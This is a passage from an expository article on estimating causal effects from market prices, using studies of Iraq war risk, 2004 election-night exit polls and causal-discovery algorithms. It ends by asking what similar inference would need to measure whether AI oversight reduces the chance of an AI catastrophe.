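Using daily prices makes the sum of products almost zero in this example, but the two price levels remain perfectly correlated. Subtracting the expected decline is a better remedy. If O has a price of 0.5 and 49 months left, a month in which nothing happens should lower the price by about 0.7 percentage points, and only the rest of any change reflects new information.

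Several deadlines for the same event make the correction more reliable. One week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket contracts gave a strike a 0.20 chance by 28 February, 0.63 by 31 March and 0.75 by the end of the year. If the daily chance were constant, a 0.75 chance by the end of the year would imply only 0.03 by 28 February and 0.16 by 31 March, so traders expected a strike soon. Fan and colleagues treat the price for the latest deadline as the chance that the event happens at all, and divide earlier prices by it to get information about timing. An analyst comparing two events should do the same, because otherwise a delay in one may look like evidence that it will never happen.

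As worded, X can't come true before 2031, so its price would not drift down with O's. If an exchange listed contracts on a restriction and a catastrophe "by 2028", their prices would drift down together while neither had happened.

### What traders expected from a war

Some researchers have used news about one event to estimate its effect on another market. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) measured war risk with a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein lost power by a given date. It compared the contract's price with oil and share prices from September 2002 to February 2003. The table shows the price changes that accompanied a ten-point rise in the probability of war.

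| Method | Oil, dollars per barrel | S&P 500 share index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price levels | +0.92 | −2.6 percent |
| Daily changes | +0.54 | −0.35 percent |
| Daily changes, with the contract's next two changes included | +1.00 | −1.1 percent |
| Five-day changes | +1.12 | −1.45 percent |
| Twenty-day changes | +1.31 | −1.85 percent |
| Daily changes, using an expert's odds to remove noise | +1.20 | −4.4 percent |

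Daily changes give the smallest estimates, probably because the contract traded thinly and reacted late. For the last row, Leigh and colleagues used odds of war published by a journalist at *Slate* who did not follow the betting or oil markets. They kept only the part of the contract's movements that these odds predicted, which removes random trading noise. They also allowed for a crisis in Venezuela that was pushing up oil prices at the time. Their preferred estimates were about $1 for oil and −1.5 percent for shares. They extrapolated these to a $10 rise in oil and a 15 percent fall in shares if war became certain.

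That extension is less certain than the correlation. Leigh and colleagues say that both markets were probably responding to a third factor, geopolitical news. For example, a report that Iraq had chemical weapons might raise the chance of war and also make the Middle East look more dangerous even without a war. The full difference between war and peace would then be a poor estimate of the effect of deciding to invade.

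Rigobon and Sack, in *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets*, also found that war risk raised oil prices and lowered share prices. Their technique relies on differences in volatility. If war news is heavier on some days while other influences are about as strong as usual, they can attribute the extra co-movement on those days to war news. This separates the effect of war news from that of unrelated shocks, but it still doesn't measure the effect of war itself.

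### Election night and the flawed exit polls

A surprise that changes the chance of one event without revealing anything else about the other gives much better evidence. *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) uses one from the day of the 2004 US presidential election. At about 3 p.m., flawed exit polls suggested that George W. Bush would lose to John Kerry. The price of a bet on Bush fell from 55 to 30 cents on the dollar, then rose to 95 cents by midnight as officials counted the votes. The polling error was unrelated to the state of the economy, so changes in share prices during those hours mostly reflected what traders expected a Bush presidency to do.

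Snowberg and colleagues compared these movements with those in the 17 months before the election. The table shows the estimated difference between a Bush and a Kerry presidency.

| Data | S&P 500 | Oil, dollars per barrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election night, 10-minute changes | +1.5 percent | +1.11 |
| Election night, 30-minute changes | +2.1 percent | +1.71 |
| Before the election, daily changes | +8.7 percent | +0.39 |
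| Before the election, 20-day changes | +24.3 percent | −12.55 |

The earlier data give too large an effect on shares, by a factor of about ten in the longer comparison. A strong economy raises share prices and also helps an incumbent president win. For oil, the longer comparison gives an imprecise estimate with the opposite sign, perhaps because cheap oil helped Bush's chances.

The two studies show why measuring price changes over longer intervals doesn't reliably correct for prices that adjust slowly. In the Iraq study, longer intervals gave the small market time to catch up. In the months before the election, they probably also picked up more of the economy's influence on the vote. Both effects make the estimate larger, so its size alone doesn't show which has occurred.

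The election-night design has its own weakness, because people were still voting when the exit polls leaked and might have changed their behavior. Snowberg and colleagues found no sign that they did. Estimates from 2000 and from elections back to 1880 were similar, with shares 2 to 3 percent higher after a Republican victory. All these figures measure what traders expected, which may differ from the actual effects of the president's policies.

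### Drawing causal diagrams from prices

Surprises like these are rare, so some researchers try to recover causes from ordinary price histories. In *CausalAlpha*, Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta (2026) applied the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal diagrams, to market prices and the topics of messages on six Telegram channels. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables become independent once other variables are held fixed, then uses the pattern of remaining lines to add arrowheads where it can.

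Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta had 267 days of data. When they repeated the analysis on 500 random resamples, the arrows in their main results appeared in only 25 to 53 percent of them. With a strict statistical threshold, an arrow ran from news coverage of conflict to the share prices of energy companies, but with looser thresholds it ran the other way. They prefer the first direction partly because it fits economic theory, so the prices alone did not establish the direction. They have also built a version that includes Polymarket prices but have not reported its results.

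More data would not be enough in Ana's model. If the analyst leaves out R, the algorithm finds a link between O and X but cannot separate out the part that comes from R, because the standard version assumes that every common cause is in the data. If the analyst includes R, all three pairs of variables remain linked whatever is held fixed, so the algorithm cannot determine the direction of any of the three links. Adding C doesn't help, because C is independent of O and X once R is known. The dates in the questions rule out X causing O, but the analyst would still need to measure R well and assume that nothing else causes both O and X.

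### What the same inference about AI would need

To estimate the effect of oversight from prices, an analyst would need a surprise that changed the chance of a restriction without giving traders new information about how dangerous AI is. The US export-control directive of June 2026 would be a poor choice, since traders would wonder what the government knew about AI's dangers. A better choice would be a court ruling on a procedural question, such as whether an agency has the power to restrict releases, or a close vote decided by one legislator's illness.

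For concentration, the surprise should change who owns the chips without changing how many exist or what they can do. A ruling on a merger between two large chip owners might qualify, but a fire at a chip factory would not, because it could also slow AI progress.

The effect would be hard to detect. If a ruling raised the price of O by 25 percentage points, the price of X in Ana's model would fall by only 1.9 points. If unrelated trading typically moved the price of X by two points over the same few hours, the analyst would need about five independent surprises as large as the ruling before the average effect was twice its standard error. The price of X might not move at all, because a wide range of wrong prices can persist when traders must tie up money until 2035 to correct them. A lack of reaction would be weak evidence that oversight has no effect, unless the same market had recently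 responded to other news.

Shares in AI companies trade much more, but their prices reflect expected profits. A restriction that delayed a product could lower the developer's share price while making a catastrophe less likely.

A panel could avoid some of these problems. An organizer could ask the same forecasters for P(O) and P(X) the day before a scheduled court ruling and again the day after, then ask whether the ruling had changed their view of how dangerous AI is. Forecasters who said no would provide the cleanest comparison, though the organizer would have to trust that they knew why their numbers had moved.
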